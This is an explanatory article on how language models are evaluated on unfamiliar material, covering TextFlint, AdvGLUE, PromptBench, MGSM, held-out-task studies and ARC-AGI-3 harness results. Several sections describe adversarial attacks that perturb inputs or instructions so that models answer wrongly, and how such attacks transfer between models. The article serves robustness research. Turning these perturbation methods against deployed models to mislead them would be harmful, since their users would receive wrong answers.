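# How language models are tested on unfamiliar tasks, wordings and languages: TextFlint, AdvGLUE, PromptBench and MGSM

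## What counts as an unfamiliar task for a language model

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given stretch of text. Large language models can translate, classify documents, write code and solve mathematical problems, and researchers compare them by their scores on benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions with known answers. A model with a high score may have the skill the benchmark was meant to measure, or the questions may resemble its training data so closely that it can answer them without that skill. Researchers use unfamiliar material to try to distinguish between these explanations. Four well-known tests of this kind, TextFlint, AdvGLUE, PromptBench and MGSM, use material that is unfamiliar in different ways.

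### Training and prompting

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This stage needs no human labels. Developers then finetune many models, training them further on a smaller collection of examples chosen for some purpose. With BERT, a 2018 Google model, and its successors, they usually finetuned a copy of the model for each task. A task is a kind of problem with its own inputs, outputs and rule for a correct answer, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

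Larger models made the separate copies unnecessary. As Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers on natural language processing, describe the change, researchers began to rewrite tasks as pieces of text for the model to complete. The text that the model receives is the prompt. It contains an instruction, which describes the task, and a sample, which is the particular piece of data to work on. A zero-shot prompt stops there. A few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples, which the model can imitate although its parameters stay as they were. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write the two forms as [P, x] and [P, E, x], with P for the instruction, E for the examples and x for the sample. (They reserve the word "prompt" for P, where common usage means the whole text.)

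One example uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), a collection of sentences from film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. One instruction that Zhu and colleagues used for it was "Read the provided excerpt and choose between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its sentiment". One possible excerpt, for which the correct answer is "positive", begins "The primitive force of this film seems to bubble up" and traces that force to the collective memory of the combatants.

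### Why a test from the same source can flatter a model

For decades researchers tested a model by splitting a dataset at random, training the model on one part and scoring it on the other. Scores on such tests rose fast. Hupkes and colleagues report that results on GLUE, a suite of English language-understanding tasks that includes SST-2, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later.

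The weakness of this method is that a random split puts the same quirks in the training and test data. If the people who wrote the examples had a habit, a model that has learned only that habit scores well on both. This problem is well documented in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In two popular datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, a negation in the second sentence was a good sign that the pair was a contradiction, and models could often find the right answer from the second sentence alone. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list other shortcuts, including the number of words that two sentences share and the position in a passage where answers usually appear. A sentiment classifier might get by on counting words of praise. A test set full of words like "wonderful" and "tedious" would not reveal this, but the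 sentence about the combatants is a fairly demanding item because it has hardly any words of praise.

A model's score on test questions from the same source as its training data can hide weaknesses on altered questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Adversarial GLUE*, the paper that introduced AdvGLUE. They tested ten models trained on GLUE's own data on both the ordinary questions and a harder set consisting mostly of altered ones. ELECTRA, which had the best average of the ten on ordinary GLUE, got 97.1% of the ordinary SST-2 sentences right and 58.6% of the harder ones. Answering "positive" every time would have scored 58.5% on the harder set, since 830 of its 1,420 sentences are positive. The contrast overstates the danger from everyday typing errors, because Wang and colleagues kept a machine-made alteration only if it had already made three other models answer wrongly.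 The results also come from models of 2021, which have long since been superseded.

Researchers call a systematic difference between training data and test data a distribution shift. Hupkes and colleagues define it by splitting the probability of an input x and its answer y into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y | x) is which answer goes with it. A covariate shift changes only p(x), a label shift changes only p(y | x), and a full shift changes both. An example of a changed answer is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

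Sometimes the text does not show which of these situations holds. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that evaluators overestimate a model's performance when they ignore shifts in variables that the model cannot capture from the text. One such variable would be the product being reviewed, if the reviewer never names it.

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps answering correctly under a distribution shift or a perturbation. A perturbation is a small change to a text, such as a typo or a synonym, that should not change the correct answer. Kumar and Mishra formally define robustness by whether the output remains "stable or correct", but a stable output can be wrong. A program that always answers "positive" is perfectly stable, so only measuring its accuracy would reveal its errors.

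### Five kinds of unfamiliarity

The film-review item can be unfamiliar to a model in five ways. The mildest is for the item, unchanged, to be a new example of a known task. Wang and colleagues took their source sentences from the development portion of GLUE, so a model trained on the 67,349 SST-2 training sentences would not have seen this one, though it would have seen thousands like it. If the data were split at random, there is no distribution shift. A shift occurs when the example comes from a different source, as in the studies Hupkes and colleagues cite, in which sentiment classifiers were trained on reviews of certain products and then tested on reviews of new products.

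An altered input is a sample that someone has changed while leaving the instruction alone. In AdvGLUE, the word "bubble" in the film review becomes "bybble". A human reader would notice the typo and keep reading, but all three models that Wang and colleagues tested on the sentence switched their answer from positive to negative. An altered input chosen because it makes some model fail is called an adversarial example.

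Testers can instead leave the review intact and change the instruction, for example by dropping a letter from "Choose" or replacing "excerpt" with "passage". Zhu and colleagues point out that one instruction usually serves for many samples, so a single bad wording can spoil hundreds of answers, while a misspelling in a review, such as "bybble", spoils only one. It is also easy to change the instruction too much. One program they used to alter instructions turned the SST-2 instruction into "read the standard excerpt and pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful", which their human judges rejected as unacceptable. A wrong answer to this instruction is hardly evidence of a weakness in the model, since a person might also ask what was wanted.

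A new language changes nearly all of a task's surface form but leaves the rule the same. In French the review could begin "La force primitive de ce film", and it would still be positive. Hupkes and colleagues treat a move to another language as a full shift. They also report evidence that some languages are further apart than others for a model. A multilingual version of BERT, finetuned on labelled English data, generalised well to languages in other scripts but had systematic trouble between languages with different word order, such as English and Japanese.

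A tester can present a new task by keeping the sentence and changing the question, for instance by asking whether the review is toxic. The same sentence may then need a different answer, since, as Hupkes and colleagues note, a text can be negative in sentiment and positive for toxicity. The test needs an instruction, because the model otherwise has no way to know which question to answer. Toxicity detection is new to a model trained only on sentiment, but not to one whose finetuning included comment moderation. Researchers who want to be sure a task is new leave it out of the finetuning data entirely and call it a held-out task.

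New tasks are also the hardest of the five to delimit. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use the word "task" loosely, and cite work in which using words such as "any" and "ever" correctly can count as a subtask. In *Evaluating Large Language Models*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2023) observe that tasks have begun to get harder to tell apart as benchmarks move from single tasks to broad capabilities, often without providing training data.

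The taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues offers a check on this division. It has six types of generalisation, and the correspondence is only partial.

| Kind of unfamiliarity | The film-review item | Closest type in Hupkes and colleagues | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example of a known task | A different review, perhaps of a different product | Domain, compositional, structural | None of the four as its main purpose |
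| Altered input | "bubble" becomes "bybble" | Robustness | TextFlint, AdvGLUE |
| Altered instruction | A typo in "choose" | No type of its own | PromptBench |
| New language | The review in French | Language | MGSM, with arithmetic in place of reviews |
| New task | Is the review toxic? | Task | None |

New tasks and new languages each match one of the six types in Hupkes and colleagues' taxonomy. New examples cover three more: texts from another domain, familiar elements in new combinations (compositional), and unfamiliar grammatical forms (structural), though someone studying grammar would want to separate these. The sixth type, robustness, mainly means the ability to work without relying on accidental patterns in the training data. This is narrower than the usual sense, but altered inputs are one way to test it. The taxonomy has no heading for altered instructions. Kumar and Mishra list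 sensitivity to prompt variations separately from adversarial attacks, and place unfamiliar languages under out-of-distribution data. Each of the five kinds therefore has some published support, though no single scheme contains exactly these five.

### Where the four benchmarks fall

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit for testing models on altered inputs across 12 established tasks. The toolkit can also select existing examples without altering them, such as the longest fifth of a dataset. It handles both Chinese and English, but its purpose is to vary the text within a task, and it does not test whether a skill learned in one language carries over to the other.

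AdvGLUE also tests altered inputs, on five of the GLUE tasks. A minority of its items are deliberately awkward sentences that people or templates produced from scratch, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying".

PromptBench, which Zhu and colleagues now call PromptRobust, tests language models on altered instructions across 8 tasks and 13 existing datasets. MGSM tests them on new languages by posing the same arithmetic word problems in 11 languages.

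None of the four benchmarks presents a wholly new task. Sentiment analysis, inference, translation and school arithmetic were already standard tests, and a model may have been trained extensively on each.

Survey headings can obscure the difference between an unfamiliar task and a familiar task in unfamiliar wording. Guo and colleagues discuss PromptBench under "prompt robustness" and an evaluation with AdvGLUE under "task robustness", by which they mean robustness within particular tasks, such as translation or question answering, rather than on unseen ones. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists PromptBench under adversarial robustness. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) places AdvGLUE among robustness benchmarks beside BOSS, which tests models on data from other distributions, and CIF-Bench, which tests whether they can follow instructions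 in Chinese. Li, Liu and colleagues treat adversarial robustness, domain generalisation and dataset bias as three lines of out-of-distribution evaluation. These groupings are defensible because every benchmark in them departs from the training data in some way. But a good result on AdvGLUE shows only that a model can still do tasks such as judging sentiment when the spelling is odd, not that it can pick up a task it has never met.

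### Overfitting, contamination and transfer

Overfitting to a benchmark can raise a score without any gain in skill. It happens when developers keep consulting the same test questions while they decide which version of a model to keep. Gui and colleagues warn that repeated evaluation on one test set produces overly optimistic estimates. Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a model on the 872 sentences of the SST-2 development set, and each version has a true accuracy of 95%. Chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and if their errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would score nearly 97%. Real versions share many of their errors, which makes the overestimate smaller, but the bias is always upward.

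Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* calls testing on existing data risky for this reason, since evaluators cannot be sure what the training data included. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers assume that the test differs from the training data but have not checked, often because they have no access to that data. The problem affects all five kinds of unfamiliarity, because whether a sentence, a wording, a language or a task is new to a model depends on its training data, which developers of large models often do not release. Once AdvGLUE went online, even "bybble" could enter the next model's training data and no longer be unfamiliar.

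"Transfer" has two senses in this literature. Attack transfer is the degree to which adversarial examples found on one model also mislead another. Cross-lingual transfer is the degree to which a skill a model shows in one language also appears in another, as when a model that learned sentiment from English reviews can judge French ones. High cross-lingual transfer is desirable, but high attack transfer means that different models share a weakness.

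How well attacks transfer between models also affects how far a robustness score can be trusted. Zhu and colleagues found it too expensive to search for adversarial instructions on GPT-4, so they tested it with instructions found by attacking ChatGPT. If those instructions transfer poorly, GPT-4 will seem more robust in their results than it would against an attack designed for it.

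## Tasks withheld from training

Researchers have tried to test models on new tasks by leaving an existing kind of task out of the finetuning data, changing the rules of a familiar task, or inventing tasks. How new a task is depends on what counts as the same task and on what was in the model's pretraining data.

### Leaving out a cluster of datasets

The first method grew out of instruction tuning, finetuning a pretrained model on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, often did much better with a few worked examples in the prompt than with none. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether instruction tuning would help a model with tasks left out of the tuning.

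"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. Each dataset had ten instruction templates, up to three of which reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. The paper then finetuned LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on all the clusters except one and tested it on that one. It started again from the original LaMDA-PT for each held-out cluster. The resulting family of models, one for each held-out cluster, is called FLAN.

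Sentiment analysis was one of the clusters. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, LaMDA-PT scored 51.0% without worked examples, which is about chance. FLAN, which was finetuned on translation, inference and other tasks but not on sentiment analysis, averaged 92.6% across the instruction templates. LaMDA-PT could already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, since it scored 92.3% without finetuning when its prompt contained five worked examples. Finetuning therefore probably taught it to do this from an instruction alone, rather than teaching it a new task.

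To check whether finetuning on many tasks would produce such gains even without instructions, Wei and colleagues finetuned a version on the inputs and outputs alone. It averaged 37.3 over four held-out clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already amount to continuing a text. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven datasets of commonsense reasoning and coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to). In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered performance on held-out tasks.

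Sanh, Webson and colleagues ran a similar experiment for BigScience, an open research project, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They trained a single model, T0, while withholding four tasks: natural language inference, coreference resolution, sentence completion, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. They chose inference because most people are never trained in it yet find it intuitive. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and it equalled or beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

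FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when Wei and colleagues used, for each dataset, the instruction that worked best on labelled development examples. Sanh and colleagues instead reported the median over all their instructions, arguing that picking the best one leaks information about the held-out task. They also found gains in a model of only 3 billion parameters, whereas Wei and colleagues had found losses at 8 billion. Differences in pretraining and in the variety of the instructions might explain this, but Sanh and colleagues did not settle the question.

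A year later, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered a much larger collection in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition and examples of right and wrong answers. The team held out 154 tasks of 12 types for testing, 119 of them in English. They also removed every training task that drew on the same source dataset as a test task, because a model that had learned to write questions about certain passages would have an advantage in answering questions about them. This left 757 training tasks for the English test.

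Super-NaturalInstructions reports scores in ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The paper's own model, Tk-Instruct, has 11 billion parameters and scored 62.0 on the held-out English tasks. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and its own instruction training, scored 52.1. Copying the answer from one of the examples in the prompt would have scored 28.5, and a model finetuned on labelled data from the test tasks scored 74.3. Tk-Instruct's score was therefore nearly three quarters of the way from the copying score to the finetuned model's score.

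The variety of the training tasks mattered more than the amount of data for each. A smaller version of Tk-Instruct stopped improving after 64 examples per task, but it improved by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled. Wei and colleagues had also found that adding clusters of training tasks generally helped, except for the sentiment analysis cluster.

### Where one task ends and another begins

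A held-out score depends on which datasets the researchers count as the same task. Wei and colleagues treated a dataset as unseen only if the finetuning data contained nothing from any task cluster it belonged to. This is stricter than leaving out only that dataset, but they acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

The two 2021 papers disagreed about which tasks were too similar to natural language inference to train on before testing it. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase detection from the training data for their inference test because they considered it too similar. Sanh and colleagues kept it. They argued that two sentences are paraphrases only if each follows from the other, whereas inference runs in one direction, and they cited evidence that training on a paraphrase dataset first made a model worse at one inference dataset. They held out sentence completion,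 partly because it might be too close to inference, but Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on a commonsense cluster that included several sentence-completion datasets before testing it on inference.

Question answering is even harder to separate from other tasks, because almost any task can be phrased as a question. Sanh and colleagues point to ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions all amount to coreference resolution, or identifying what something refers to. They kept ReCoRD out of T0's training but considered it impractical to search every other dataset for such questions.

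T0's results on HellaSwag show how much the choice of withheld datasets can affect a score. HellaSwag is a sentence-completion dataset in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. T0's median score was 33.65%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A second version, T0+, was also trained on HellaSwag and several other datasets, and its median was 85.79%. Scores on COPA and Story Cloze, two sentence-completion datasets still withheld from training, rose by only about three points, although they were already above 90% and had little room to improve. These two datasets still counted as unseen for T0+ under a rule that excludes only the dataset itself, but not under the rule of Wei and colleagues, because the model had now been trained on sentence completion.

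T0's low score on HellaSwag was also partly due to the prompt's wording. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction and had the model continue the passage, its median score rose to 57.93% without further training. This change eliminated nearly half of the difference between T0 and T0+, which had been trained on the task.

Something similar happened when Wang, Mishra and colleagues ran T0 on their own held-out tasks. It scored 32.3, barely more than the 30.2 scored by a T5 model of the same size without instruction tuning. They suspect the cause was the style of the instructions, which were definitions much longer than the instructions T0 was trained on. If so, T0 had learned to carry out new tasks only when the instructions came in a familiar format, and a test that used that format could not have revealed this limit.

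### What pretraining had already covered

All three designs control only the finetuning data. The pretraining data, much of it from the web, may contain the held-out task in some form. Sanh and colleagues thought this likely for common tasks. They note that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is the material one would use to train a model to answer questions. Film reviews with star ratings would similarly train a model in sentiment analysis.

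Both 2021 teams searched their pretraining data for copies of test questions. Wei and colleagues counted a test example as clean if it shared no run of roughly 13 words with the pretraining text. Only 0.6% of the examples in DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, were clean by this standard. However, nearly all the overlaps were in the passages, and the pretraining text never contained both a question and its answer. Across the datasets, the model did not tend to do worse on the clean examples, so copying does not seem to have raised its scores much.

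Sanh and colleagues searched C4, the web text used to train T0's predecessor, and found matches for about 9% of the HellaSwag examples and 5.2% of the hypotheses in RTE, an inference dataset. A hypothesis is a sentence that may or may not follow from a given text. Many of the RTE matches were short factual statements, such as that Paris is the capital of France. In ANLI, a newer inference dataset, only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses matched.

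Searching for matching word sequences can find copied questions, but it cannot show that a task is absent from the training data. A web page may contain the same task with different examples, which the search would miss, and C4 is far too large for anyone to read through. Wang, Mishra and colleagues could not tell whether InstructGPT had been trained on their test tasks, because OpenAI had not published the data. Withholding tasks therefore works best for researchers who do the finetuning themselves, and even they can only say that a task was missing from the finetuning data.

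FLAN and T0 both followed instructions for kinds of task left out of their instruction training, which is what their designers wanted to test, and they often did much better than the untuned models. The results are much weaker evidence that either model acquired a new skill, as LaMDA-PT's SST-2 scores suggest.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another approach can use tasks that appear in the training data. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took tasks that models did well and changed a convention each task relies on. They describe a task as a function f_w: X → Y, which turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w. For arithmetic, w includes the number base, and the default is base 10 because most sums in written text use it. A counterfactual task keeps the procedure and changes w.

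Take the sum 45 + 38. In base 10, 5 + 8 makes thirteen, so one writes 3 and carries 1, and 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8. In base 9 the left-hand digit counts nines. The units again come to thirteen, but thirteen is one nine and four, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The results are:

Base 10: 45 + 38 = 83

Base 9: 45 + 38 = 84

The sum 45 + 38 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, where the numbers stand for 41 and 35 and their total, 76, is eight nines and four. A model that reproduces familiar base-10 sums will answer 83 in both cases, while one with a general method for carrying should get both right if the prompt explains the base.

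A model might also fail because it misread or ignored the explanation. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much simpler question, to each altered task. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, since base 9 has no digit 9, and a model that answers 19 is still using base 10. If a model passes this check but gets the sums wrong, its difficulty is in applying the rule.

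Wu and colleagues built 11 pairs of tasks in this way. In one, the model had to run programs in an invented variant of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. In another, the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting squares, and the model had to say whether a four-move opening was legal. A third replaced the premises of logic problems with statements that contradict common sense. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but they did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions.

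Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. The main objection is that an altered task may just be harder. A person who adds fluently in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, despite understanding carrying equally well. Wu and colleagues chose two-digit sums and bases that would keep the difficulty similar, but unfamiliarity itself makes a task harder. The drop is good evidence that part of a model's ordinary score comes from practice with the usual rule, but poor evidence that the model lacks the general method.

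The comparison has an advantage over held-out clusters because it does not require knowing exactly what the training data contained. Wu and colleagues claim only that base 9 is much less common in the data than base 10, not that it is absent. They included bases 8 and 16, which are fairly common, alongside the rarer 9 and 11 to see whether frequency made a difference. Their measurements are of 2023 models and do not establish how large the drop is in later ones.

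### Games made for the test

A newly invented task cannot have been in older training data. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, relies on this. The ARC-AGI series began in 2019, and its first two benchmarks consisted of static puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, presents the move to interactive games as a way to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal.

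A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees coloured shapes on a grid and acts on them one turn at a time. The games have no text or instructions. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, s5i5, controls at certain points on the screen extend, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms. The player has to discover what each control does, what the guards do and what counts as winning. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an early preview had six games of 8 to 10 levels, with new mechanics at every level.

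The preview ranked programs by how many levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. It also allowed up to 96,000 steps per game in the final evaluation, so a program could get through some levels by trying moves systematically, with little understanding of the game. The full benchmark gives more weight to efficiency. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public who had not been selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

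The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another that used the same games with a different harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each state of the game, returns the model's moves, and controls what the model can still see of earlier turns. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every developer's models. It lets a model carry notes forward, but the model must choose what to record. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model to preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

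ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The scores below are for the Semi-Private games, which are separate from the public games. A run cost about $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness and about $17,000 to $23,500 in the adapter.

| Harness | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
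| Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with effort at its maximum. Oddly, in the Standard harness the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain why.

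The adapter changes how much of its earlier work the model keeps, but it does not reveal the rules of a game, so Astra still had to work out the games by playing to score 99.9%. A game can last for hundreds of turns, and a model that fails to write down a useful discovery may have to make it again. The Standard score therefore reflects both how well a model learns an unfamiliar game and how well it takes notes. ARC Prize regards note-taking as part of the test and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. But people bring a working memory to the games without any special arrangement, so in this respect the adapter seems closer to the human test. The 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra and OpenAI's software can do together on these games, but it does not show that the model would do as well in another setting.

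Models can be compared fairly only when they are run in the same harness. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the apparent gap came from the adapter, and Sol would also have looked better with similar software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

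The same may apply to other developers' models. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands' own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores would not be comparable if the higher one came from the public games.

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could complete the games. It now reports that once a leading model has worked out the mechanics, it generally needs about as many actions as a person. Astra's notes help explain its efficiency. It recorded objects, positions and rules in its own compact notation, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for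 a planned sequence of moves. In a further trial in which it could run code, it wrote separate programs for tu93 to navigate the maze, handle combat and predict the patrols. The people in the human tests had no such tools, and ARC Prize does not treat that trial as a like-for-like comparison.

These results are stronger evidence of adaptation to new tasks than the held-out scores of 2021, because the games have hidden rules that no instructions explain. ARC Prize nevertheless says it does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. It is also hard to decide where one task ends and another begins. Some of the games are public, so a developer could train a model on them, or on imitations of them, before the test. The Semi-Private games would still be new to the model, but playing a wordless grid game with unknown rules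 would be a familiar kind of task, and would no longer count as unseen under the rule that Wei and colleagues applied to FLAN.

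## TextFlint: rule-based changes to test sentences

TextFlint, a toolkit that Gui and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released in 2021, tests models on familiar tasks with unfamiliar sentences. It rewrites the sentences of a published test set, mostly by rule, for instance by misspelling a word or reversing an opinion. It then compares a model's scores on the original and rewritten versions.

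### How the toolkit works

The user gives the input layer a dataset and a configuration file that lists the desired changes. The software splits each item into standard fields, such as the text and its label, so that the same typo program can work on both restaurant reviews and news reports. The file can also chain changes, for example by inserting adverbs into a text and then swapping the names in it for others of the same type.

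The generation layer produces the test material. Most of it comes from transformations, which are rules for rewriting a sentence. The layer can also select a subpopulation, which is a group of existing sentences that share a property. It can also run an attack recipe, which searches for a change that makes a particular model answer wrongly.

A transformation needs no access to the model, because its result depends only on the text x and the label y:

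T(x, y) = (x′, y′)

An attack recipe searches for an altered text x′ that the model f gets wrong, so that f(x′) ≠ y. It has to run the model on each trial change, and TextFlint's 16 recipes use the model's prediction scores to guide the search. An attack therefore produces sentences fitted to one model, while a transformed test set can be used to test any number of models on the same sentences.

Subpopulation tests sort the sentences by length, fluency, the phrases they contain or gender. On MultiNLI, the inference dataset, eight models averaged 88.1% on the shortest fifth of the items and 85.3% on the longest. The original labels still hold because the sentences are unchanged, but the method finds only weaknesses related to the properties chosen for sorting.

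A validator then scores the altered sentences so that the user can filter out bad ones. The report layer charts the model's drops in performance, grouped by vocabulary, grammar and meaning.

### Two changes worked by hand

TextFlint covers 12 tasks. It has 20 universal transformations, which suit most kinds of text, and 60 task-specific ones. The universal ones include typos, contractions, synonyms and changes of tense.

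One universal transformation imitates typing errors by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, turning "word" into "worf". It might change "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", an example from Gui and colleagues, to "Tasry burgers, and crispy fries". A reader can still see that the customer liked the burgers, and the program keeps the original label.

The second change is for aspect-based sentiment analysis, in which a model judges the opinion about one named thing, the target, and ignores opinions about anything else. In "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", the label for the target "burgers" is "positive". To reverse it, the program finds the word that expresses the opinion of the burgers, "tasty", and replaces it with an opposite, such as "terrible". It also changes "and" to "but", because the opinions of the burgers and the fries now differ. The new sentence is "Terrible burgers,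 but crispy fries". The program must also change the label to "negative", or it would mark a correct answer wrong.

A related rule reverses the opinion of something other than the target, producing "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", and the label stays positive. Both altered sentences contain one word of praise and one complaint, so a model that only counts such words cannot distinguish them.

Whether a change is harmless depends on the task. Another rule turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new sentence makes little sense, but the change is fair if the task is to label each word as a noun, verb or adjective. Some rules also depend on the language. Chinese speakers can double a one-character verb without changing its meaning, so 看 ("look") becomes 看看 in a test of splitting Chinese text into words. In the paper's title, "multilingual" means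 only English and Chinese.

### Does the right answer survive?

A common objection to automatic changes is that they can alter the correct answer without anyone noticing. TextFlint's validator has five measures for judging an altered sentence, but each misses some problems.

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the text is under GPT-2, an older language model | A fluent sentence with the wrong label |
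| Replacement ratio | The share of words that differ from the original | Which word changed: "Tasry" and "Terrible" each replace one word in five |
| Edit distance | The number of small edits between the two versions | The effect of an edit: "now" becomes "not" with one letter |
| Semantic similarity | The closeness of the two sentences in a numerical representation of meaning | Opposites, which can be close because they occur in similar contexts |
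| BLEU | The overlap in short sequences of words | An added "not", which leaves most sequences intact |

The measures can also give good items worse scores. A typo raises perplexity even when any reader can understand the sentence, and a correctly reversed opinion is supposed to differ in meaning from the original. None of the five measures uses the label.

Gui and colleagues also had three native speakers rate texts from 1 to 5 for plausibility and grammaticality. The sample had 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation in each task, about 50,000 texts in all. Typos in the aspect-sentiment data lowered the grammaticality score from 3.89 to 3.17 but hardly affected plausibility. The team concluded that people found the altered texts acceptable.

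These ratings address only part of the objection, because the raters did not judge whether the label was still right. One transformation turns "I love NLP" (natural language processing) into "I don't hate NLP" and keeps the same sentiment label, though many readers would call the second sentence lukewarm. The raters found texts altered by this rule slightly more plausible than the originals (3.37 against 3.26), but those scores don't measure whether the label still fits.

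A better check is to have people label the altered sentences afresh, as *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) did for a newer set of changes. Annotators first rejected texts that were not fluent or lacked the intended change, keeping 70–90% for most kinds of change. Annotators then labelled the remaining texts without knowing the original labels. They could answer "Neutral" for sentiment or "Not sure" for other tasks, and the team discarded texts that received those answers. This step might well have removed "I don't hate NLP".

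The risk of a wrong label varies with the change. A single typo rarely alters the correct answer, and the rule for reversing a target's opinion also updates the label. Synonyms and double negatives are more likely to make the label wrong, so a modest drop in scores on them could come partly from wrong labels.

### The results of 2021

Gui and colleagues made 6,903 altered datasets from 24 originals and tested 95 models and systems on them in more than 67,000 evaluations. Nearly all the models did worse on the altered sentences, though the size of the drop varied greatly.

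The clean score is the score on the unaltered sentences. The performance drop rate (PDR) is the share of it that a model loses:

PDR = 1 − altered score / clean score

When the program reversed the opinion about the target in 847 restaurant reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.44% to 37.17%, a PDR of 59% (1 − 37.17/90.44). Wrong labels could explain the full 53-point fall only if they affected more than half of the altered reviews. The accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of network, fell from 84.42% to 19.30%, which is worse than guessing at random among positive, negative and neutral. The LSTM must often have given the answer that was correct before the change, or the one most common in its training data.

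BERT also struggled with named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and classifying them as people, places and so on. Its F1 fell from 91.42 to 44.42 when names were replaced with names of another category, such as changing "I love NLP" to "I love Shanghai". F1 combines how many of the names BERT found with how many of its answers were correct. Joining several texts into one barely changed the score, although human raters had found the joined texts much less plausible than the originals.

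The paper's abstract lists inference as a third task on which BERT lost more than half its accuracy, but the detailed results do not support this. With a single change, the smaller BERT model's accuracy fell most when the program altered numbers, from 82.97% to 49.16%. Adding synonyms lowered it to 44.26%, a PDR of 47%.

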